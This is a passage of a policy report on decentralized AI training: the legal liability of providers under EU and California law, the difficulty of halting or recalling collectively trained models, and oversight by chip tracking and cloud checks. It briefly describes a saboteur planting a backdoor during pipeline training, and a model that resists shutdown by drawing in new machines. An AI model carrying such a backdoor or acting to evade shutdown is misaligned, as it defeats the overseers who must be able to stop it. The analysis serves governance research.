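| Author of the training software | the rules for combining and checking work | how the system works, but perhaps nothing about a particular run |
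| Company that starts and configures the run | the model's design, the data, the schedule and often admission | the planned size, the progress and often the list of nodes |
| Validators | which updates count and who earns rewards | how updates affect the loss, but little about dangerous abilities |
| Hardware contributors | their own machines | their own work, and either the whole model or one stage of it |
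| Token holders | votes on rules and spending, where the network has them | mostly what is public |
| Publisher of the weights | whether, when and under what license to release them | the finished model, but perhaps not how it was trained |
| Deployer | the product, its users and its safeguards | how people use the model |

One party often has several roles, as Pluralis did in the Pluralis-8B run. Kryś and colleagues distinguish algorithmic centralization, in which one server synchronizes the model, from operational centralization, in which an organization assigns work and monitors the machines. Removing the server does little to obscure who is responsible if the organization remains.

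### The provider under the EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. This applies wherever they are based and even if the model is free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat an organization that commissions a model and releases it as the provider, even if another company trained it. They also treat a developer who uploads a model to someone else's online repository as its provider. Under the guidelines, the provider of a model made by a consortium or similar collaboration is usually the coordinator but may be the collaboration itself. The guidelines explain how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of it.

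In the decentralized runs so far, the startup that configured each run is the obvious coordinator. Contributors are unlikely to be providers, because they don't release the model under their own names.

Dividing training among several parties does not reduce the compute that the European Commission counts. If a developer creates a model by averaging the weights of several models, the Commission counts the compute used to train all of those models. It also counts the compute used to generate non-public training data, including data the developer discards. This would probably cover the unused attempts in decentralized reinforcement learning.

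Providers' estimates of training compute should be accurate to within 30%, which means the highest possible total can be at most about 1.9 times the lowest (1.3/0.7). The first Gauntlet run would not have met this standard, because its developers knew the total only to within a factor of two.

Some duties begin far below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission generally treats a model that produces text as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, and Covenant-72B's took almost five times that. The provider of such a model must have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and keep technical documentation. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

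Open-source release removes the duties to keep documentation and appoint a representative, but not the other two. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. A network that kept its weights secret to sell access, as Long and colleagues at Pluralis have proposed, would not qualify. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

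Someone who modifies another party's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. For Covenant-72B, that threshold would be 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, far more than most fine-tuning needs.

This test is harder to apply to a network like Teutonic, where participants build on one another's models. If eight participants took turns adding 10% to the compute used so far, the total would more than double, but each modification would be well below the one-third threshold. The guidelines have no rule for adding up changes by different people.

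### California and the meaning of "person"

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer much as New York's law does, as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of" a model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train. A company that starts a decentralized run fits this description even if it owns none of the hardware. The person must also have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. A company might argue that only its contributors used the computing power, but this defense would be weak if the company had planned the run.

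Individual contributors are much less likely to be frontier developers. If 2,900 of them shared a run of 10^26 operations equally, each would do only about 3 × 10^22.

It is unclear whether the whole group could be one "person", because SB 53 does not define the word. The term must include companies, since the law has special rules for developers with high revenues. Another California law, which voters passed in 1974, defines a person to include any "group of persons acting in concert", according to Justia's *CA Govt Code § 82047* (2025). A court might conclude that legislators would have used similar words in SB 53 if they had meant to cover loose groups. Or it might decide that an association is a person in the ordinary legal sense.

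Even a startup that is clearly a frontier developer may face no civil penalty for violating SB 53. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. But the law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent decentralized AI startups had raised only about $145 million in total from investors.

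### What courts have held about decentralized organizations

The closest precedents concern decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups that run a project through software on a blockchain and whose token holders vote on decisions.

In 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading platform and charged its predecessor, bZeroX, over the same violations. The court held that the CFTC could sue Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that people form for a common purpose without a charter. Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO* explains that the commodities law applied because its definition of a person includes associations.

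Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so the CFTC won by default in June 2023. The CFTC (2023) announced a penalty of $643,542 and permanent bans on trading and registration. The order also covered companies that hosted the DAO's website or provided its domain name.

The judgment did not settle which members would have to pay. The CFTC had argued that anyone who voted with their tokens joined the group, according to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* finds it unclear whether the court meant to use voting as the test for liability. Default judgments also carry limited weight as precedents. A lawyer explains in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* that members had a reason not to contest the case, since anyone who defended the DAO might have become personally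 liable for its actions.

A later case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), went further into who the members are. Lido DAO pools customers' cryptocurrency and keeps part of the returns. An investor who had lost money on its tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let most of the case proceed. He rejected the argument that Lido was only software. Anyone could copy the code, but the investor was suing the organization that ran one version of it, and that organization allegedly had a treasury and more than 70 employees.

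Under California law, people who run a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they don't intend to. Each partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's obligations. Chhabria kept three of the firms in the case because they had allegedly helped run Lido or planned to. He dismissed the fourth, Robot Ventures, because the plaintiff had alleged little more than that the firm bought tokens.

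Miles Jennings, general counsel of a16z Crypto, an affiliate of one of the defendants, objected that even posting in a forum could now make someone liable, according to The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*. His objection seems overstated, since Judge Chhabria dismissed Robot Ventures from the case. But Chhabria left open exactly who the members were and accepted that they might turn out to include everyone who had voted. He also had to assume that the investor's allegations were true, so he decided only that the case could go ahead. It was still in progress in January 2025, according to Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* (2023).

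By this reasoning, publishing training software would probably not make its author a partner in every network that used it, but voting on which model to train might make someone a partner if the network aimed to make a profit. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposed giving contributors partial ownership of a model in proportion to their computing work, along with transferable credentials for using it. Such contributors would look much more like co-owners of a business than people who rent out a graphics card for a fixed fee.

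Partners could also be liable for harm caused by a network's negligence. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, which Chhabria cites, a court let negligence claims proceed against a DAO's alleged partners. A person harmed by a decentralized model might bring a similar claim.

However, partnership law makes members liable only for obligations the group already has. The securities law in the Lido case defines "person" to include partnerships, much as the commodities law includes associations. Under SB 53, a court would first have to decide whether the network was a person. A volunteer network that did not seek profit would not be a partnership, though it might still be an association.

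### Joint control of personal data

European data protection law is better suited to shared responsibility. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and parties that decide this together are joint controllers. They must agree on how to divide their duties, but the people whose data is processed can exercise their rights against any of them. If several controllers are responsible for the same harm, each can be liable for all of it.

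A party can be a controller without seeing the data. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community was jointly responsible for notes its members took while preaching door to door, even if it had no access to the notes. In a 2019 case about Facebook's "Like" button, the court limited a website operator's joint responsibility to the steps whose purposes and means the operator had helped decide.

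Hospitals that design a federated model together would therefore probably be joint controllers, even though each keeps its own records. A company that trains a keyboard model on customers' phones would probably be a controller even if their messages never left the phones. If the operator of the hospitals' server only combined updates on their instructions, it would usually be a processor, which has narrower duties.

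Attackers can sometimes recover training data from the models that peers exchange in gossip learning, so a hospital in such a network might have duties toward other hospitals' patients as well as its own.

### A worked example

Suppose a company designs a language model and starts a permissionless training run. Three hundred contributors supply the computing power, independent validators score their updates, and a foundation publishes the weights for free under its own name. The company plans to train for 80 days at 10^23 operations a day, for a total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. On day 40, new contributors double the network's speed, and the expected total rises to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

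The model will pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold on day 70, but the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will. The company can work this out on day 40, so the deadline is day 54. The Act's drafters expected developers to know before training ends, because developers allocate compute in advance. A permissionless network has less control over how much compute it gets, so the company would have to keep updating its estimate.

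On day 54, however, nobody has placed the model on the market, so it may be unclear who the provider is:

- If the foundation commissioned the run, the foundation is the provider.
- If the company and the foundation are working together, the provider is usually the coordinator, which here is probably the company.
- If the foundation later takes the weights and releases them independently, the company has developed the model without releasing it and the foundation has released it without developing it. The guidelines do not directly address this case.

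It is also unclear whether the Act applies if the foundation has no business activities. The Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free, and whether a charitable release qualifies depends on the circumstances.

If the company is the provider, its main duties would be as follows. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the last three.

| Duty | When | Main difficulty |
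|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | by day 54 | the compute depends on who joins |
| Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and reduce systemic risks | from day 70 at the latest, and throughout the model's life | updates keep arriving from people the company cannot supervise |
| Protect the model and its hardware | from day 70 at the latest | the hardware belongs to 300 other parties |
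| Report serious incidents | without undue delay | incidents may involve copies the company does not control |

Taking part would not by itself give validators and contributors these duties. A validator might be the first to notice sabotage, but the guidelines do not require it to tell the company.

The security duty is especially hard to apply to an open network. The Commission's AI Office treats the theft of a model's parameters as a possible serious incident, but in data-parallel training every contributor receives a full copy, so it is unclear what would count as theft.

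If the provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model as a systemic risk on its own initiative. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a provider with turnover below €500 million is therefore €15 million.

A business that builds a chatbot on the model would normally be responsible for the chatbot, and the model's provider for the model. But if the provider clearly excluded the EU from its release, a business that used the model there anyway would become the model's provider. It would then have to assess a model whose training it might know little about.

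SB 53 would not apply to this run because its compute is too low. If the run were ten times as large, the company would be a frontier developer because it initiated the run. A frontier developer's transparency report is due when it deploys the model, but here the foundation publishes it. The company might count as deploying the model when it gives the foundation the weights. Sending copies to contributors would not count, because the law's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly for development.

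### Networks with no company behind them

The company in this example resembles Pluralis or Covenant AI, which were publicly identified, had staff and controlled their training runs. The legal questions become much harder if an anonymous programmer publishes the software and disappears, token holders vote to start training, and the network posts the weights online automatically.

The AI Act's definition of a provider includes any "other body", which might cover such a network, and the guidelines allow a collaboration itself to be the provider. But the Commission would still need someone to answer its questions, carry out the tests and pay any fine. Under SB 53, it might be impossible to identify one person who initiated the training.

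A court could instead look for large token holders who took part in decisions. In the Lido case, two founders lived outside the United States and the third's whereabouts were unknown, but the investor could still sue well-known investment firms. This approach would not work if the holders were anonymous or each had only a small stake.

A regulator could more easily find the businesses that supported the network, such as the cloud company that stored its updates or the website that offered its weights. The Ooki order shows that a court may include such companies in its order even when nobody appears in court for the network. Businesses that sell products based on the model are also easy to identify, but by the time they do so, other people may already have copies of the weights.

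## Does decentralized training make AI safer or more dangerous?

Supporters and critics of decentralized training largely agree that, if it worked at scale, it would take control of advanced models away from a few companies and from the governments that can give those companies orders. Supporters see this as protection against the abuse of power, while critics fear that nobody could stop a dangerous model.

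### The developers' case and their interests

Developers of decentralized training say they want to keep a few companies from controlling AI. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, described Pluralis's goal as an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the emerging oligopoly. According to Pluralis Research's *A Third Path*, today's open models exist only because wealthy corporations give the weights away. Gensyn asks whether people are comfortable with one or two companies controlling all the leading systems. The concentration of compute makes oversight through compute possible, but *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes that concentration as a bottleneck that decentralized training "attacks".

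They also hope to make money. Pluralis Research will consider itself successful if people can earn an income from creating models this way and from helping to train them. By mid-2025, investors had put about $50 million into Nous Research, $43 million into Gensyn and $7.6 million into Pluralis, according to Kryś and colleagues. Jake Brukhman, whose firm CoinFund backed Pluralis, told Fortune (2025) that the company would "change the world" if its approach worked.

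Long also made the most developed safety argument on this side. His 2024 position paper proposed "Protocol Learning", in which paid contributors train a model together, own it jointly and cannot extract its weights. He said the most significant long-term risk was that nobody could switch such a model off. But he argued that openness about training, shared governance and wider access would lower the overall risk from advanced AI. He did not estimate the size of any of these effects, so his conclusion is a judgment.

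Long argues that users of a company's model cannot know whether someone has planted harmful behavior in it, and that a decentralized network would remove this risk entirely because its data, algorithms and design would be public. Later experiments by Ersoy and colleagues contradict this. In them, a saboteur working from one stage of a pipeline planted a backdoor that publishing the data and code would not have revealed. Openness also doesn't require decentralization, as the Marin project showed. And if nobody can extract a network's weights, outside researchers cannot inspect them.

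### Can anyone stop a run or a finished model?

Decentralization has different effects on an authority's ability to halt training, to withdraw a finished model that someone is hosting, and to recall weights that are already in circulation.

Long calls the difficulty of halting a collectively trained model the "No-Off Problem". A company can shut down its model by cutting the power to its servers, but a network keeps running as long as enough machines remain to hold the model. If the model earns good money, stopping it would require contributors to give up income and newcomers to decline to replace them. Long adds that a model able to influence people might keep attracting new machines, even if it had no awareness or aims of its own. No network has yet trained a model for which this is a realistic concern.

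He writes that all participants would have to withdraw within a short time. In fact, fewer would be enough. Suppose a network splits a model into ten stages with ten copies of each, and every node is equally likely to leave. The model survives if each stage still has at least one copy, which has a probability of

[1 − (share that leaves)^10]^10

| Share of nodes that leave at once | Chance that the model survives |
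|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 70% | 75% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 90% | 1% |

An authority would therefore have to remove most of the nodes quickly. In a system like SWARM, nodes move to stages that are short of workers, so the network could fill the gaps if it lost the same number of nodes over several weeks. Removing the ten nodes of a single stage would also work, but the authority would have to know which nodes they were. Long and colleagues' design for unextractable weights assigns nodes at random and does not reveal which stage each one holds.

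Long suggests that, as an emergency measure, outsiders who considered a training run dangerous could join it repeatedly and submit bad gradients until training failed. This would be expensive, and it would work only if the network checked contributions imperfectly. Better defenses against ordinary saboteurs would also block this emergency measure, and Long concludes that physically disrupting communications might then be the only option left. Bad gradients would also have no effect on a model that had already finished training.

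These problems will mostly arise in future networks, because today's still depend on a few people and companies. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of suspending token payments to Covenant AI's projects. Dare also alleged that Steeves controlled the group of three people who manage upgrades to the network. Steeves denied that he could suspend payments on his own, according to The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder*. If Dare was right, one person could cut off a project's income. But the projects restarted without Covenant AI, so removing a team does not necessarily end its work.

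Withdrawing a hosted model is much simpler when one company runs it. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced the same day that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It also questioned the reason for the order. It understood that the government had learned of a way around one model's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor software flaws that were already known.

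Brukhman took this case as an argument for decentralization. According to ZippFeed's *CoinFund's Brukhman*, he said that no single jurisdiction could restrict access if training ran across a network. Long considers that same feature the greatest long-term risk. Which of them is right depends on whether the government's order is justified, and nobody knows how to build a network that resists only mistaken orders.

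Decentralized training alone would not produce this effect, because a company that hosted the resulting model could still switch it off. The network would also have to run the model. This is possible on a small scale. Long cites Petals, which ran a 70-billion-parameter model on volunteers' machines at up to 6 tokens per second.

Recalling weights is the hardest of all, however the model was trained. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls verifying that a model has been deleted an unsolved problem. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies and checkpoints on different machines. A developer that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival government. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI. He argues that they should focus on training, because a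 model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few.

Decentralized training makes that stage harder to control, but the difficulties depend on how the network divides the model.

| | One company, closed weights | Network where each node holds the whole model | Network with unextractable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting training | The company can do it | Hard without a central team, since any remaining node has the model | Hard without a central team, but training ends if every copy of one stage disappears |
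| Withdrawing the model | The company can do it | Anyone with a copy can host it | Most nodes have to stop |
| Recalling the weights | Possible in principle, but hard to verify | Every contributor may have kept a copy | Nobody has a full copy, if the protection works |

Unextractable weights would therefore help with recall but make withdrawal harder. If such a network shut down, the model would be gone, provided the protection had worked and the organizers had kept no checkpoints.

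### Does it spread dangerous abilities further than open weights already do?

Kryś and colleagues expect decentralized training to help spread powerful models, but they take no position on whether it is good overall. They recommend judging it by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists. They write that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the leading ones and society develops good enough defenses.

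By this test, the added risk is very small today. Covenant-72B performed about as well as a model from 2023, while anyone can download Meta's much newer model with 816 billion parameters. Someone looking for a dangerous open model would have no reason to choose one that volunteers trained.

Further training of an existing open model is a more plausible concern, because reinforcement learning needs less communication. The evidence that decentralized networks do this well is mixed. Kryś and colleagues cite a later evaluation in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though whether decentralization caused this is unclear.

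Long argues that Protocol Learning would reduce misuse, because nobody could take the weights and strip out the safeguards, and contributors would have to agree to any change. This protects the public only if the contributors want the safeguards. In his earlier essay, Long wrote that small networks could make products such as adapters that alter the "safety profile" chosen by a model's designers.

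In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, the investor Brukhman (2026) calls decentralized networks a third competitor that is closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. The figures don't support this, because the compute used in decentralized training runs has recently grown no faster than Epoch AI's estimate of compute growth at the leading companies.

A network doesn't have to catch up with the leaders to become dangerous, however. If a certain level of ability is dangerous, better algorithms could eventually bring it within reach of a much smaller run. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 210 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. If networks never grew but got the full benefit of better algorithms, they could match the ability of today's 10^26 FLOP models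 in

log(210) / log(3) ≈ 4.9 years

at the slowest rate, and in 1.3 years at the fastest. The wide range shows how little anyone knows about this. Networks would probably take longer, because they are unlikely to get the full benefit.

But companies that release open weights would benefit from the same algorithms, and they have more compute, so they would probably get there first. Decentralized training would add a lot of risk mainly if these companies stopped releasing their strongest models, by choice or because governments prohibited it. Kryś and colleagues make a similar point about companies turning to closed models. Long expects companies to stop, because he thinks giving away such expensive models is unsustainable. As of late 2026, companies were still releasing them.

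Barnett takes decentralized training seriously even though current runs are small. He is concerned with a future in which governments ban large training runs, and he lists training across small, unmonitored clusters among the main ways to evade such a ban. He considers advances in this kind of training hard to reverse, and algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. He says nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade, but only if distributed training keeps scaling.

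### Does it reduce the concentration of power?

Long expects networks that pay their contributors to gather far more computing power than any company could. Companies would then gain more by cooperating than by racing each other, and people in smaller countries could own part of a leading model and help decide how it works.

His main evidence is Bitcoin mining, which drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. That is around 70 times the draw of the 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. But electricity is a misleading measure, because AI hardware costs much more per watt than mining machines. Epoch AI estimates that an AI site costing as much as Bitcoin's equipment would draw one gigawatt, only about four times as much as Meta's chips.

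Even a network of that size might not spread power evenly. Long accepts that contributors with more compute would have more influence. He adds that the owner of a large cluster can join a network, while scattered machines cannot join a company's private run. The biggest owners would therefore have a choice that small contributors lack. Kryś and colleagues note that the largest cloud companies can quickly adopt any technique that improves decentralized training, and expect them to stay ahead.

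In practice, ownership of Bittensor is highly concentrated. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) measured how stake, the tokens that give holders influence, was distributed within the network's separate projects. The average Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one holder has everything, was about 0.98, as it would be if 2% of the wallets held all the tokens in equal shares. Rewards were much less unequal among the participants who do the computing, at 0.53, but not among validators, at 0.98.

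The study also found that larger and older projects were less concentrated. Another measure, the sum of the squared shares, leveled off at about 0.08 after six months, the value that 12 or 13 equal holders would produce. The authors conclude that growth and age make a project more decentralized, but the data show only a correlation. One person can also have several wallets, so wallets are an imperfect guide to people. Token counts don't measure the kind of control that Dare accused Steeves of having. As *Counterweights and Complementarities* (2026) points out, using a blockchain does not make a project decentralized unless its governance is decentralized too.

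So far, decentralized training has let more people take part but has not weakened the leading companies. In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center published a survey by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of alternatives to concentrated AI, based on 36 interviews. They found working alternatives everywhere except in chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training, and they argue that these alternatives do not have to match the leading models to be useful. If they are right, spreading power may depend more on who can run and adapt good models than on who trains the largest ones.

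### Does it open up private data without exposing it?

Kryś and colleagues think decentralized training may have an advantage in using private data. There is far more private data, including conversations, car sensor readings and security camera recordings, than data on the public internet. Its owners might allow training on it if the data never left their machines. Countries could also train a model together without sending their citizens' data abroad.

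Federated learning on phones shows that part of this works, but the serverless methods with strong privacy guarantees have trained only small models. Nobody has shown that private data held by many owners would make a leading language model much better, or that the gain would outweigh the accuracy lost to the noise added for privacy.

Singh and colleagues, who support decentralization, acknowledge that the strongest cryptographic protection is not yet practical. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but makes training far slower. When several owners encrypt their data with different keys, combining the data takes even more work. Singh and colleagues also warn that anonymity makes it easier to poison a model without being held accountable.

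Keeping data in place also does not ensure that the people it describes have consented to its use. The owner of a security camera can agree to let a model train on its recordings, but the people in them may never find out. Patients may object to a use of their records that their hospital has approved, even if the records never leave the building.

The networks that cause the most concern about shutdown do not offer this benefit. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B trained on public text, and Long describes learning from private data as a fundamentally different goal from his own. A group of hospitals training a diagnostic model has known members, needs little compute and can agree to stop. Governments could therefore support that kind of training while restricting very large runs that anyone can join.

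## How could oversight adapt?

If overseers cannot assume that a large training run takes place in a large building, they can either track hardware, money and people more closely or use rules that depend less on compute. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* takes the first approach and recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblowing, and cluster limits based on memory as well as speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 hardware measures by how close they are to working and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed.

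### Controlling who gets the chips

Export controls require a license to ship advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries. The United States has restricted AI chip sales to China since October 2022. The controls limit how much hardware anyone there can gather, whether at one site or many, which makes hidden training runs harder to carry out. They don't affect a network whose contributors bought their chips legally in other countries.

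Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this for companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Overseas data centers that supply these companies with large amounts of computing power need a license for advanced chips and must check who owns or controls their customers. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

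*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) puts the limit at 12 million points of processing performance. A chip's points are its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 points, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 34% of full speed, that many H100s could do about 2 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, a fifth of the EU threshold. The eight B200 chips of a Covenant-72B participant have only about 290,000 points in total. If the limit applies to each supplier separately, a Chinese company could organize an open network without any participant coming near the limit.

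Congress may soon add stricter chip controls. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three of them. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require tracking. Congress had not released the final text as of December 4.

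Such controls are expensive for sellers. The Dutch equipment maker ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China. People also evade the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that people smuggle computers with the company's chips into China.

### Tracking the chips

A chip registry would record each advanced chip's owner from the factory to the scrapyard, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as feasible soon, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features below 14 nanometers in 2023. A registry would show how many chips a company had across all its sites, and missing chips could point to a hidden training run. For an open network, it would list many small owners without showing that they were working together. Sellers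 and owners would also have to report every transfer, including second-hand sales.

Location verification checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Light travels 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shenzhen, 2,600 kilometers away, could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 17 milliseconds. The owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could make it seem closer only by extracting the key.

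The same taxonomy cites an estimate that a network of a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the replies. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not which of two neighboring data centers it is in.

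Nvidia has started to introduce such checks itself. On November 30, 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that buy its chips and rent them out, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses signal delays and server data, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is around 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin.

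The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists location signals, inspections and company statements as the options. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company, a member of the association, could implement them.

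*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger's reading of the version that a House committee passed in March, points out two weaknesses. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the bill's requirement. The bill also refers to "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits, so a smuggler could have time to rearrange the chips before inspectors arrive.

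Even perfect location data would not show what a chip was computing or which other chips it was working with, so it could not reveal a decentralized run in which every chip was where its owner had declared it.

### Building limits into the chips

Some engineers propose chips that stop working without permission. In one design, thousands of small circuits each control logic that the chip needs. Each circuit has a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and only a signed license can renew it. A circuit takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use at most half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. In a milder scheme, a chip with an expired license would keep running at 1% of its normal speed.

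Licensing could apply to one company's sites, a hidden run or an open network with no operator, because every chip would need permission. However, the authority would have to know which chips to refuse. In a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over 23,000 chips, each chip performs only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, and its meter does not show that it is part of a larger run.

No such chips exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and many older chips would still run without licenses.

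The main objection is political, since whoever issued the licenses could switch off other countries' computers. Requiring several governments to approve each decision would spread this power, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. Resistance to tampering is a smaller problem than it seems. The taxonomy argues that inspectors mainly need to see whether someone has tampered with a chip, as they can with the seals on nuclear equipment.

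Another proposal would limit data transfers between chips outside an approved group to 1 gigabyte per second. Low-communication training has largely made this limit obsolete, because 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second is more than Streaming DiLoCo needed in simulations. A much lower limit would interfere with other scientific computing, and nobody has worked out where to set it.

### Counting memory as well as speed

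A rule for registering clusters could also include a memory limit. In data-parallel training, every node has to hold the whole model, however slow its chips or connection. At 12 bytes per parameter, a full copy of Marin's 535-billion-parameter model needs 6.4 terabytes, the memory of about 80 H100s. This is true even though training uses only 23 billion parameters for each token. A node built from older chips might hold this model without exceeding a limit on computing speed, but it would exceed the memory limit.

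The thresholds now in force in the EU and California count only operations. A memory rule would make hidden runs and large nodes in open networks easier to find, but their operators could respond by splitting the model into a pipeline, as Agora did with 24-gigabyte cards. They could also move some of the data structures used in training into ordinary memory. If the rule counted ordinary memory too, it would cover many database servers unrelated to AI.

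### Cloud providers and chip sellers

Cloud providers could check who their customers are and track how much compute they use. Heim and colleagues compare this to airlines, which verify passengers' identities, keep records and refuse to board some people. The new export rule requires such checks for certain foreign customers. Egan and Heim propose more broadly that providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

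If providers issue a warning at 25% of the threshold, a customer who divides a run equally among five of them will not trigger any warnings. If all five reported large totals to a public agency, the agency could add them up without the providers having to show one another their customer lists. The agency would also need to know who owns each customer, because a developer could rent through five shell companies.

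Software can help recognize training from power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites tests in which such software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. That still leaves many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs, and the software correctly classifies 95% of each kind, it will flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when customers spread a run across providers.

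Customer checks work for a company that trains at rented sites and could expose a hidden run on rented chips, but they would miss the small contributors to an open network. They also take some privacy from all customers. Strict rules in one country may send business to another, so Heim and colleagues consider adoption by many countries essential.

Chip sellers can also ask who will use their chips. Faisal cites a report by The Information that Nvidia wants to see neoclouds' customer lists, including each customer's needs, before it allocates chips. This gives one private supplier information about the market that few public bodies have, on terms it has not published.

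### Whistleblowers, accountants and inspectors

A hidden training run at the scale of leading models leaves payment records. Auditors who looked at chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity contracts together might notice spending that doesn't match any declared project. Such a run also needs staff, any of whom might report it.

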